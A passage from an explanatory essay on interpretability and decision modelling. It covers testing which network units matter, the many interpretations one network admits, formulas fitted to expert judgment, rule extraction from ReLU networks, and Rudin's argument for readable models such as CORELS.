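For example, suppose the claim is that some set of three units works more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best set in fact works 94 per cent of the time. The nearest rival is a network in which that set works exactly 90 per cent of the time. For two success rates p and q,

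D* = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which gives 0.0102 for 0.94 and 0.90. Dividing 3 by this gives about 293 swaps. If the best set works 92 per cent of the time, the minimum is 1,260, and at 91 per cent it is 5,230. Halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive to establish. The test that He and colleagues actually used needed about 1,280 swaps in the first case.

They also built two networks for which D* is exactly zero if the experimenter can only set the input and read the output after a fixed delay. One has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but their outputs have the same probabilities. Recording a single unit inside distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. This is a version of Quine's problem of the two grammars that can be solved if someone can look inside.

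The method also works on larger models. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about small sets of attention heads. Showing that some set of three heads is enough takes much less computation than showing that no smaller set is, because the second claim requires testing every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 swaps.

### Several explanations of one network

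Knowing which units matter does not fix what they compute. Recall the staircase light, which is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Write x and y for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. The following network computes the right answer:

- Unit A = x + y.
- Unit B = x + y − 0.5, or zero if that is negative.
- Output = 3A − 4B, where 1 means the light is on.

| Switches up | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
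|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose someone wants to explain each unit as a yes-or-no test. She could count A as "yes" from 1 upwards, so that it detects whether at least one switch is up, and B as "yes" only at 1.5, so that it detects whether both are. The light is then on when A is "yes" and B is "no". But she could also count A as "yes" only at 2 and B as "yes" from 0.5 upwards, which reverses their roles and also fits every case.

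Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in a slightly larger network for the same task, with two layers of three hidden units. They found 85 parts of the network that each gave the right answer on their own. On average, each part had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a system of yes-or-no tests, or about 45,500 in all. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest still left more than one.

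These were toy networks, and the figures partly reflect the methods used. Méloux and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no tests as explanations, but unit A in the example above counts the switches, which neither interpretation captures. A part of a network that gives the right answer on its own may also be redundant and contribute little when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations should also account for the parts they leave out, which might eliminate many of the alternatives. They add that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them predict the network's behaviour and help people control it.

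He and colleagues found much less ambiguity when they asked only which components matter. In each of the five models that needed two attention heads, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs passed the 90 per cent cutoff. Finding that pair doesn't establish what the two heads compute, and several answers may fit.

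## How well short formulas predict what people decide

A weighted score like the bank's can also describe how a person judges. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, who proposed using such scores to find out how corn judges rated corn. An analyst needs only the facts the judge saw and the ratings he gave, and doesn't have to ask him for his rules. Getting experts to state their rules was the step that held up the builders of expert systems.

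### Fitting a formula to an expert

Suppose a loan officer rates 200 applicants from 1 to 10 after seeing their incomes and debts. An analyst then builds a formula that multiplies income by one number and debt by another, and adds both results to a constant. The usual method is to choose the three numbers that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's scores and the officer's ratings. The formula is called a linear model because each extra thousand of income always adds the same amount to the score. It describes how the officer rates applicants rather than how likely they are to repay, because the analyst uses no information about who repaid.

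Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted such models to the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Other information had already established whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic, an older term for people with conditions such as chronic anxiety. The task looked unsuitable for a weighted score because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the separate scores.

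Goldberg measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relation. On average, a clinician's formula had a correlation of 0.77 with the clinician's own ratings. The average correlation with the patients' diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians' ratings and 0.31 for the formulas. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they modelled. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the clinician in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

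The margins were small, and neither the clinicians nor their formulas were very accurate. The best possible weighted score for these patients reached only 0.46.

### Why a formula can beat the person it copies

A formula fitted to a clinician's judgments, without any knowledge of the right answers, can do better than the clinician because people apply their own policies inconsistently. Suppose a loan officer scores applicants only on how long they have been in their jobs. Her policy is to give two points plus one for each year, but her mood adds or subtracts a point.

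| Years in job | Rating under her policy | Effect of mood | Rating she gives | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | +1 | 7 | 6 |

She rates the applicant with two years in his job below the applicant with one. The straight line that best fits her four ratings is 2 + years, which is her policy, so it ranks the two applicants in the order her policy implies. If people who stay in their jobs do repay more often, the line will predict repayment better than she does. The effects of her moods cancel exactly in this example, but in real ratings they cancel only roughly, and more closely when there are more ratings.

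A formula also removes departures that were well judged. The officer may have marked an applicant down because she knew his employer was about to close. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects. A judge's accuracy r, meaning the correlation between her ratings and the truth, is

r = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

- G is the correlation between the judge's formula and the best formula for the truth (0.68 for the typical clinician).
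- R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between that best formula and the truth (0.46).
- R<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between the judge's formula and her ratings (0.77).
- C shows how far her departures from her formula match the truth's departures from the best one (0.08).

The judge's formula is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G × R<sub>e</sub> = 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the clinician, the first term falls to 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the second adds 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. The total of 0.29 differs from the reported 0.28 because these are rounded averages. By departing from their formulas, the clinicians lost about 0.07 in accuracy and gained back about 0.05.

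So the departures contained some insight as well as noise. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed the same ratings and found that formulas that included how widely a patient's scores varied fit the clinicians' judgments better than the linear ones did. The clinicians seem to have been partly right that they were responding to patterns.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also removes noise, because their random errors tend to cancel out. The averaged ratings reached 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to the averages reached only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise and the formula still missed the patterns.

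### Almost any weights will do

Dawes and Corrigan tested whether the formulas had captured the sound part of each expert's policy by replacing the experts' weights. They took five studies, put all the facts in each on a common scale and decided beforehand whether each fact should count for or against. They then generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, and also tried equal weights. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

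| What people judged | Judge | Judge's formula | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

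Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every study. A formula can therefore beat an expert without capturing anything special about how that expert weighs the facts, because different weightings of the same facts tend to rank people similarly. Even if two facts X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

Dawes thought the experts contributed mainly by knowing which facts to look at. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

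Experts sometimes do better than the formulas modelled on their judgments. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and their formulas 72 per cent. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 per cent of the formulas did better than the officers they were modelled on. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

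*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 fitted formulas. By the paper's count, the formulas were more accurate than the people in 42 tasks, although several of those differences round to zero. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.10 for the experts. This suggests that a weighted sum usually does about as well as an expert.

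### Paramorphic models

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned against reading such a formula as a description of thought. He called a mathematical model of a judge paramorphic because it may match every judgement without showing the process that produced it. The term comes from mineralogy, where a paramorph is a mineral that has changed its crystal structure but kept its chemical composition, as when aragonite turns into calcite. The two minerals have the same chemical formula, so the formula cannot distinguish them.

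The ellipses in the last row of the table show how misleading a close match can be. Experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, elongation and greyness. Each feature matters only in combination with another. But adding the three features gives scores that have a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, so someone who had mastered the rule would look almost exactly like someone who added. The two methods differ only in certain cases. For example, an ellipse with features 1, 1 and 5 and one with features 2, 2 and 3 both add up to 7, but the rule gives them values of 11 and 16.

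The same difficulty affects Hoffman's most elaborate example. A psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores, and described a method in which some scores mattered mainly when they were extreme and others worked in pairs. Hoffman built a formula from that description. Its results correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated at 0.91. The weighted sum's closer match doesn't show that the psychologist was adding up weighted scores.

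Hoffman accepted this limit because he thought scientific models had to predict judgements but did not have to resemble anything inside the judge. The fit of a weighted sum is therefore good evidence that a short rule can describe a person's judgements, but very weak evidence about which rule guides them.

### How much is there to predict?

A correlation of 0.77 might mean that a formula misses something, or that the person is too erratic for any formula to do better. Studies of choices between gambles have a way of telling these apart. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

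completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude guess, such as a random one. A lookup table provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error. If many people have priced the same lottery, the table predicts that the next person will give their average price. With enough data, no rule that uses only the prizes and the odds can do better on average.

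Suppose the naive error is 100, the theory's error is 62 and the table's is 60. The theory has removed 38 of the 40 removable points, so it is 95 per cent complete, even though most of the original error remains. Fudenberg and colleagues report 95 per cent completeness for prospect theory when people put prices on lotteries.

The same measure can show that a theory is weak. When people make up a sequence of coin tosses, they avoid long runs and depart from randomness in other small ways. Fudenberg and colleagues tried to predict each made-up toss from the seven before it. The best theory they used was only 24 per cent complete. A table with one row for each of the 128 possible seven-toss sequences captured regularities that the theory missed.

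Completeness depends on which lotteries the experimenter chooses and which facts the predictor may use. A new fact, such as the person's age, could lower the achievable error and make the same theory look less complete.

A formula may also score high on completeness only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, takes the theories' parameters from earlier published estimates and tests how well the resulting formulas predict lottery prices they were never fitted to.

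Under this test, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85 per cent of its own. A third theory, in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept 3 per cent. Prospect theory still gave the best combination of predicting accurately and ruling out behaviour. The test is strict because it averages over all the plausible published numbers, which penalises a theory when researchers disagree about them. By this measure, about a third of prospect theory's success came from the fitting, which puts a figure on the earlier doubt about whether the theory is fully written down.

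### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Lookup tables need many answers to each question and cannot predict answers to a new one. A neural network can generalise, but human choices are noisy, so it needs a great deal of data to find the pattern. To provide enough data, Bourgin and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, collected more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that, with data on this scale, a network free to learn any pattern predicted choices between gambles better than every existing psychological theory. The theories had therefore missed regularities in people's choices.

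Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tried to identify those regularities. They kept the basic structure of the old theories but learned the shapes of the curves through training. For example, one network had to multiply values by decision weights, as prospect theory does, but the value and weight curves could take any shape. They then removed restrictions one at a time to see which ones made the predictions worse.

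People's treatment of one gamble seemed to depend on what the other one offered, which conflicts with prospect theory's important assumption that a person values each gamble separately. The best readable theory that Peterson and colleagues found has two value curves and two weighting curves, blends them differently for different pairs of gambles, and predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network. It keeps most of prospect theory and adds that people do not apply the same version of it to every choice. However, a network sets the blend for each pair, so part of the theory is still a set of learned network weights that nobody has turned into a short statement.

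### A language model trained on experiments

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues instead took a language model of 70 billion parameters and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It still predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story.

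Critics deny that Centaur's predictions explain anything about people. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that Centaur could repeat up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. It therefore cannot be working within human memory limits, though it may match human choices in the experiments it was trained on. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with a command to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given to the original task, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the transcripts rather than on understanding the task.

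Both objections concern the process, and Hoffman would have called Centaur paramorphic, but its predictions can still be useful. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to estimate how much of people's choices could be predicted, much as Fudenberg and colleagues used the lookup table. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model proposed a short rule: pick the product that more experts favour, and if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers changed the rule to weigh the majority's preference and the experts' reliability together, it predicted about as well as Centaur.

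### Searching for short programs

Other researchers have automated the search for such rules. Much of their work uses a task in which a person or an animal repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards at different and often changing rates. The textbook rule keeps a running value for each option and moves it part of the way towards each new result. If the value is 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way, a win (counted as 1) raises it to 0.6 and a loss (counted as 0) lowers it to 0.4.

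In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model write small programs to replace rules like this. They scored each program on how well it predicted real choices, gave the best ones back to the language model to improve, and repeated the process many times. The final programs predicted the behaviour of people, rats and fruit flies better than the best models scientists had written by hand. Milena Rmus and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Generating computational cognitive models using large language models* and found programs that matched or beat published models in tests of learning, memory, planning and decision-making.

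In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained very small networks to predict choices. Networks with one to four units often predicted better than the classical models and about as well as much larger networks. A network with one unit carries a single number from each choice to the next, so a researcher can graph how each win or loss changes it.

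These results are encouraging for the view that short rules fit human decisions, but the tasks were simple, with few options and a clear reward. The magistrates' bail tree comes from a less tidy setting, and Katsikopoulos and Canellas report that simple rules have also predicted election results better than complex algorithms. In all of this work, even a readable program could be paramorphic, meaning that it predicts decisions without describing how people make them.

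### What the formulas leave out

Some of the remainder is inconsistency, which no formula can predict. Hoffman had people rate the same profiles twice, several days apart. For one person who judged intelligence from nine facts, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.88, and a weighted sum matched the ratings as closely as that level of consistency allowed. For a second person, a weighted sum left about 18 per cent of the variation unexplained even after Hoffman allowed for inconsistency, so that person was doing something besides weighting the facts and adding them up.

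Another part of the error comes from differences between people. A lookup table for lotteries gives everyone the same prediction, so a theory can be 95 per cent complete and still be wrong about the price a particular cautious person will name. Fitting a separate formula to each person, as Goldberg did, reduces this error but requires many decisions from each of them. Most of the remaining error comes from dependence on context. Peterson and colleagues found this kind of dependence between gambles, and the clinicians saw it in their patients' scores. Researchers can sometimes describe it in a few more lines, as in the product-ratings experiment.

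When someone has already reduced a decision to a few numbers, short formulas often capture most of what can be predicted about it, although the made-up coin tosses are a clear exception. But the experimenters chose those numbers. In the Hodgkin's study, doctors had to identify the features in each biopsy before a formula could add them up, and none of these formulas describes how they did that.

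## How much of a learned model a set of rules can capture

An analyst who fits a formula to a loan officer's ratings can only approximate how the officer decides. For many neural networks, however, the analyst can use the weights to derive a set of if-then rules that gives the network's answer in every possible case. But there can be too many rules for anyone to read or even store.

### Converting the loan network into rules

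A hidden unit in the loan network is off when it passes on zero and on otherwise. Engineers call such a unit a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Once someone fixes which units are on, the rest of the arithmetic is an ordinary weighted score. Two units have four on-off patterns:

| Unit A | Unit B | When this happens | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | income is above debt + 10 and below 2 × debt | 2 × income − 3 × debt − 30 | lend if above zero |
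| on | off | income is above debt + 10 and at least 2 × debt | income − debt − 30 | lend if above zero |
| off | on | income is at most debt + 10 and below 2 × debt | income − 2 × debt − 20 | always refuse |
| off | off | income is at most debt + 10 and at least 2 × debt | −20 | always refuse |

The applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 35 falls in the top row. Her score is 120 − 105 − 30 = −15, the same score the network gave her. Simplifying the four rows produces the two-line version of the network that posed a challenge to Demichelis's argument.

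The method also works for networks with more layers. Once the pattern in one layer is fixed, every total in the next layer is a weighted sum of income and debt, so the analyst can state exactly when each unit in that layer is on. Some patterns are impossible. If the network had a third unit equal to debt minus income, that unit could never be on at the same time as unit A, so the analyst would delete any rule that required both. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) turns this procedure into an algorithm. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network without feedback loops has an exactly equivalent decision tree, in which each question compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.

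Some networks, including most large language models, use units that follow a smooth curve. An analyst can replace the curve with short straight pieces, but the rules are then only approximate, and there may be far more of them, according to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025).

### How quickly the rules multiply

On a chart of income against debt, the boundary between "on" and "off" for each hidden unit is a straight line. The lines divide the chart into regions, and each region needs its own rule. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) counts the regions by adding one line at a time. A new line can cross each of the m existing lines once. These crossings divide the new line into m + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts a region in two. Ten units can therefore produce up to 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56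 regions.

More inputs allow many more regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the maximum for a single layer of n units and d inputs as

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. With 100 units and 10 inputs, this comes to about 19 trillion. If there are at least as many inputs as units, every on-off pattern can occur, and there are 2<sup>n</sup> of them. That is about a million for 20 units and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

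A trained network may have far fewer regions than the maximum, but counting them can be very hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the problem is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

One can also see the network as a compressed version of the tree. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2<sup>M</sup> endpoints, so 30 units can represent about a billion rules, which a list would have to state one by one.

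Monke and colleagues keep the tree manageable by building only the branches that the training examples use. For a bank with records of 10,000 borrowers, the tree would have at most 10,000 endpoints, and the bank could add a branch whenever a new applicant needed one. Extrapolating from smaller networks, Monke and colleagues estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. By the same extrapolation, Nguyen's full conversion would take around 6 × 10<sup>49</sup> years.

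Monke and colleagues concede that the resulting tree is about as complex as the network, and suggest reading one branch at a time. On the branch for the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 35, each thousand of income adds 2 to the score and each thousand of debt subtracts 3. Her income contributed 120, her debt −105 and the constant −30. These figures are exactly what the network computed when it refused her. An applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 20 is on a different branch, where each thousand of income or debt changes the score by only 1. Monke and colleagues compared such exact figures with those from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate the importance of each input by altering inputs and recording how the output changes. The estimates differed from the exact figures, and the gap was larger on complex tasks.

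Even one branch is hard to read when it adds up hundreds of inputs. A cleverer notation could not shorten the rules for every network. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, can hold at most 2<sup>24,000</sup> different texts, while a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible settings. Many settings behave identically, but unless nearly all of them do, most have no one-page description. A particular trained network might still have one, because training does not choose settings at random.

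### Shorter rules that are sometimes wrong

Engineers were extracting approximate rules from networks long before these exact conversions. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a network without looking at its weights. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the network on the training examples and record its answers, whether or not they are correct.
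2. Find the question that best separates the examples the network accepts from those it rejects, and split them by that question.
3. If few examples reach a branch, invent plausible new ones that meet the branch's conditions, and run the network on those as well.
4. Split next whichever branch seems likely to improve the tree's fidelity most, and stop when the tree reaches a chosen size.

Step 3 gives TREPAN an advantage over a program that learns a tree from the bank's records alone. The bank may have only six past borrowers with high income and very high debt, but the network can classify as many invented ones as TREPAN needs.

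Choosing the size in step 4 means trading fidelity against length. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over incomes from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, and the analyst allows only rules that compare one figure with a fixed threshold. She divides debts into bands and picks the best income threshold for each. With two bands, the best list is "if debt is 30 or less, lend when income is above 45; if debt is higher, lend when income is above 75". This list agrees with the loan network on 92.5 per cent of applicants.

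| Bands of debt | Fidelity to the network (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 92.5 |
| 4 | 96.25 |
| 10 | 98.5 |
| 100 | 99.85 |

Once the list has two bands, halving the errors takes twice as many rules. The network's boundary is sloped, and rules of this kind can only follow a slope in steps, so the list can't match the network exactly unless it has a separate line for every possible debt. But two rules that compare income with a multiple of debt do match it exactly, so allowing more complicated conditions can make a list much shorter.

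Nguyen and colleagues measured this trade-off on 20 tasks, using networks with ten hidden units. They compared their exact rules with decision trees from C5, a standard program that tests one input at each split. The table gives averages for three of the tasks.

| What the network decides | C5 fidelity (%) | C5 rules | Conditions per C5 rule | Exact rules | Conditions per exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
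| Whether a room is occupied | 99.95 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Whether a particle collision produced a Higgs boson | 84.9 | 86.4 | 6.7 | 109.9 | 11 |
| Which way a simulated sheepdog should move to drive sheep | 92.7 | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 | 9 |

For the room, two or three very short rules captured almost everything the network did. For the collisions, 86 longer rules still gave a different answer from the network about 15 per cent of the time. For the sheepdog, the approximate tree was nearly four times as long as the exact one. All these networks had the same number of hidden units, so whether a short list of rules can describe a network depends at least as much on the shape of the boundary it has learned as on the network's size.

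### A rule for one decision

Someone who has been refused a loan may want an explanation of only that decision. In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed Anchors, a method that looks for a rule covering one decision and others like it. The method starts with no conditions and adds facts about the case as conditions until the model nearly always gives the same answer for altered versions of the case that meet them.

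The loan network lends to the applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 20. Among the evenly spread applicants, it lends to 60 per cent of those with a debt of 20 or less, and to about 97 per cent of those with an income of 80 or more. If the target is 95 per cent, the method stops at "income is 80 or more", which applies to 20 per cent of all applicants. Adding "and debt is 40 or less" would make the rule hold without exception, but it would then apply to only 16 per cent of applicants.

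A rule with a stated range can be accurate without describing the whole network, but covering all the network's decisions this way takes many rules. In the collision task, Nguyen and colleagues needed an average of 387 of these rules, called anchors, which was more than three times the number of exact rules. The anchors matched the network only 79 per cent of the time.

### Finding the facts that settle a decision

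A rule for one decision is most useful if it has no exceptions and mentions as few facts as possible. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard such rules are to find when each fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question. They define a sufficient reason as a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's answer, whatever the other facts are.

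Suppose a bank gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for having repaid an earlier loan and 1 for having a guarantor, and lends to anyone with at least 5. An applicant with all four has 8 points. Her job and home are a sufficient reason for the loan because they provide 5 points on their own. Her home, repaid loan and guarantor are also a sufficient reason. Dropping any of these three facts would leave fewer than 5 points, but the set is not the smallest sufficient reason, because the first one has only two facts.

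Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy for a weighted score but surprisingly hard for a decision tree. With a weighted score, one adds the facts that count most in favour of the decision, in order, until they guarantee it. With a tree, the facts along an applicant's path are always a sufficient reason, but there may be a smaller one. For example, a tree might check whether she owns a home, then check whether she has a job whatever the first answer, and approve everyone with a job. Her path includes both facts, although having a job is enough for approval. For a large tree with many overlapping branches, every known method of finding the smallest reason involves a search that can grow exponentially.

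Even checking a proposed reason is hard with a neural network. If the reason leaves 30 yes-or-no facts open, there are about a billion ways to fill them in, and any one that changes the answer disproves the reason. Finding the smallest reason requires searching through possible reasons and running such a check on each. The table summarises what Barceló and colleagues proved about four questions. "Easy" means that some method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and the terms in brackets name standard classes of hard problems.

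| Question about a decision | Weighted score | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle it? | easy | easy | hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | easy | hard (NP-complete) | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | easy | easy | hard (NP-complete) |
| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? | hard (#P-complete) | easy | hard (#P-complete) |

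Every question is at least as hard to answer for a network as for a tree or a score, which supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain. Trees are easier on one question and scores on another, so neither is easier to explain overall. Converting a network into a tree does not avoid the difficulty, because questions about a tree are easy only relative to its size, and the tree may be exponentially larger than the network.

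These results concern the worst cases, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and a particular trained network may be much easier. An analyst can also settle for a reason from which no single fact can be dropped. She starts with all the facts, tries removing each in turn, and puts it back if the remaining facts no longer settle the decision. A case with 100 facts needs only 100 checks, but each check may be hard for a network. The result also depends on the order in which she tries the facts. In the bank example, if she tries to remove the job first, she ends up with the three-fact reason instead of the two-fact one.

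### Rudin's objection to surrogates

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should stop using surrogates to explain important decisions. She claims that such explanations "must be wrong", because a simpler model that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity is wrong about one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that people cannot trust it or the model it is supposed to explain.

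The exact conversions produce a second model that is never wrong, which seems to contradict this, but they do not give the bank what it wanted from a surrogate. If the exact rules are short, as with the loan network, the bank should use them directly. Otherwise, they are too long to help anyone. Rudin's argument therefore works against a readable surrogate for the whole of a model that has no readable equivalent, but it does not show that every partial explanation is false. For example, "The network lends to anyone with an income of 80 or more and a debt of 40 or less" is true, though it leaves out most applicants.

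Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same conclusion true by definition in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They say that if a second model is completely faithful to a black box, the original was never a black box or no longer is one. This does not settle how useful an imperfect surrogate is.

A bank could reduce the problem by running both models on each applicant and withholding the surrogate's explanation whenever they disagree. But even when they agree, the surrogate may have reached the answer for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal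 record, and not race itself. If so, a formula that uses race could be paramorphic, like one fitted to a clinician's judgments, because it could match the scores well and still misdescribe how COMPAS produced them.

### Models that are rules from the start

Rudin's alternative is to train a model that people can read, so that it is its own explanation. CORELS, a program she helped develop, searches for the list of rules that minimises

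share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets the price of an extra rule. At 0.01, a rule has to correct at least one case in a hundred to earn its place. A list of three rules with a 34 per cent error rate costs 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, so it beats a list of ten rules with a 30 per cent error rate, which costs 0.40. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, but CORELS found it in less than a minute for records from Broward County in Florida:

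1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if he or she is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks enter each fact wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

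This comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of training it on data. Rudin claims more broadly that complex learned models usually predict no better than simple ones when the data consist of a few meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in predictive performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team could read the results, which helped them find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions by more than that difference.

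Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues are less optimistic. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), they argue that most companies lack the staff to build a readable model for each task, and that the basic ones they could use, such as decision trees, are not competitive with ready-made networks. They also point out that many supposedly readable models are only partly readable. For example, one type of network answers a question through named steps such as "find", "filter" and "pick the largest number", but each step is a network whose workings nobody has checked.

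Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules, according to Nautilus magazine. The company chose the rules because its staff could relate to them, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to the business.

The accuracy lost by using readable rules instead of a learned model appears to depend mainly on the data. The loss may be small or zero for a short table of meaningful facts, although networks have improved on such tables since Rudin wrote. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables predicted better on small data sets than the strongest earlier methods. They did not show that a carefully built rule list would have been much less accurate on any given table. Rules clearly do worse on photographs and ordinary text.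 Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, and nobody has written a readable list of rules that translates or holds a conversation as well as a language model.

### The pneumonia patients

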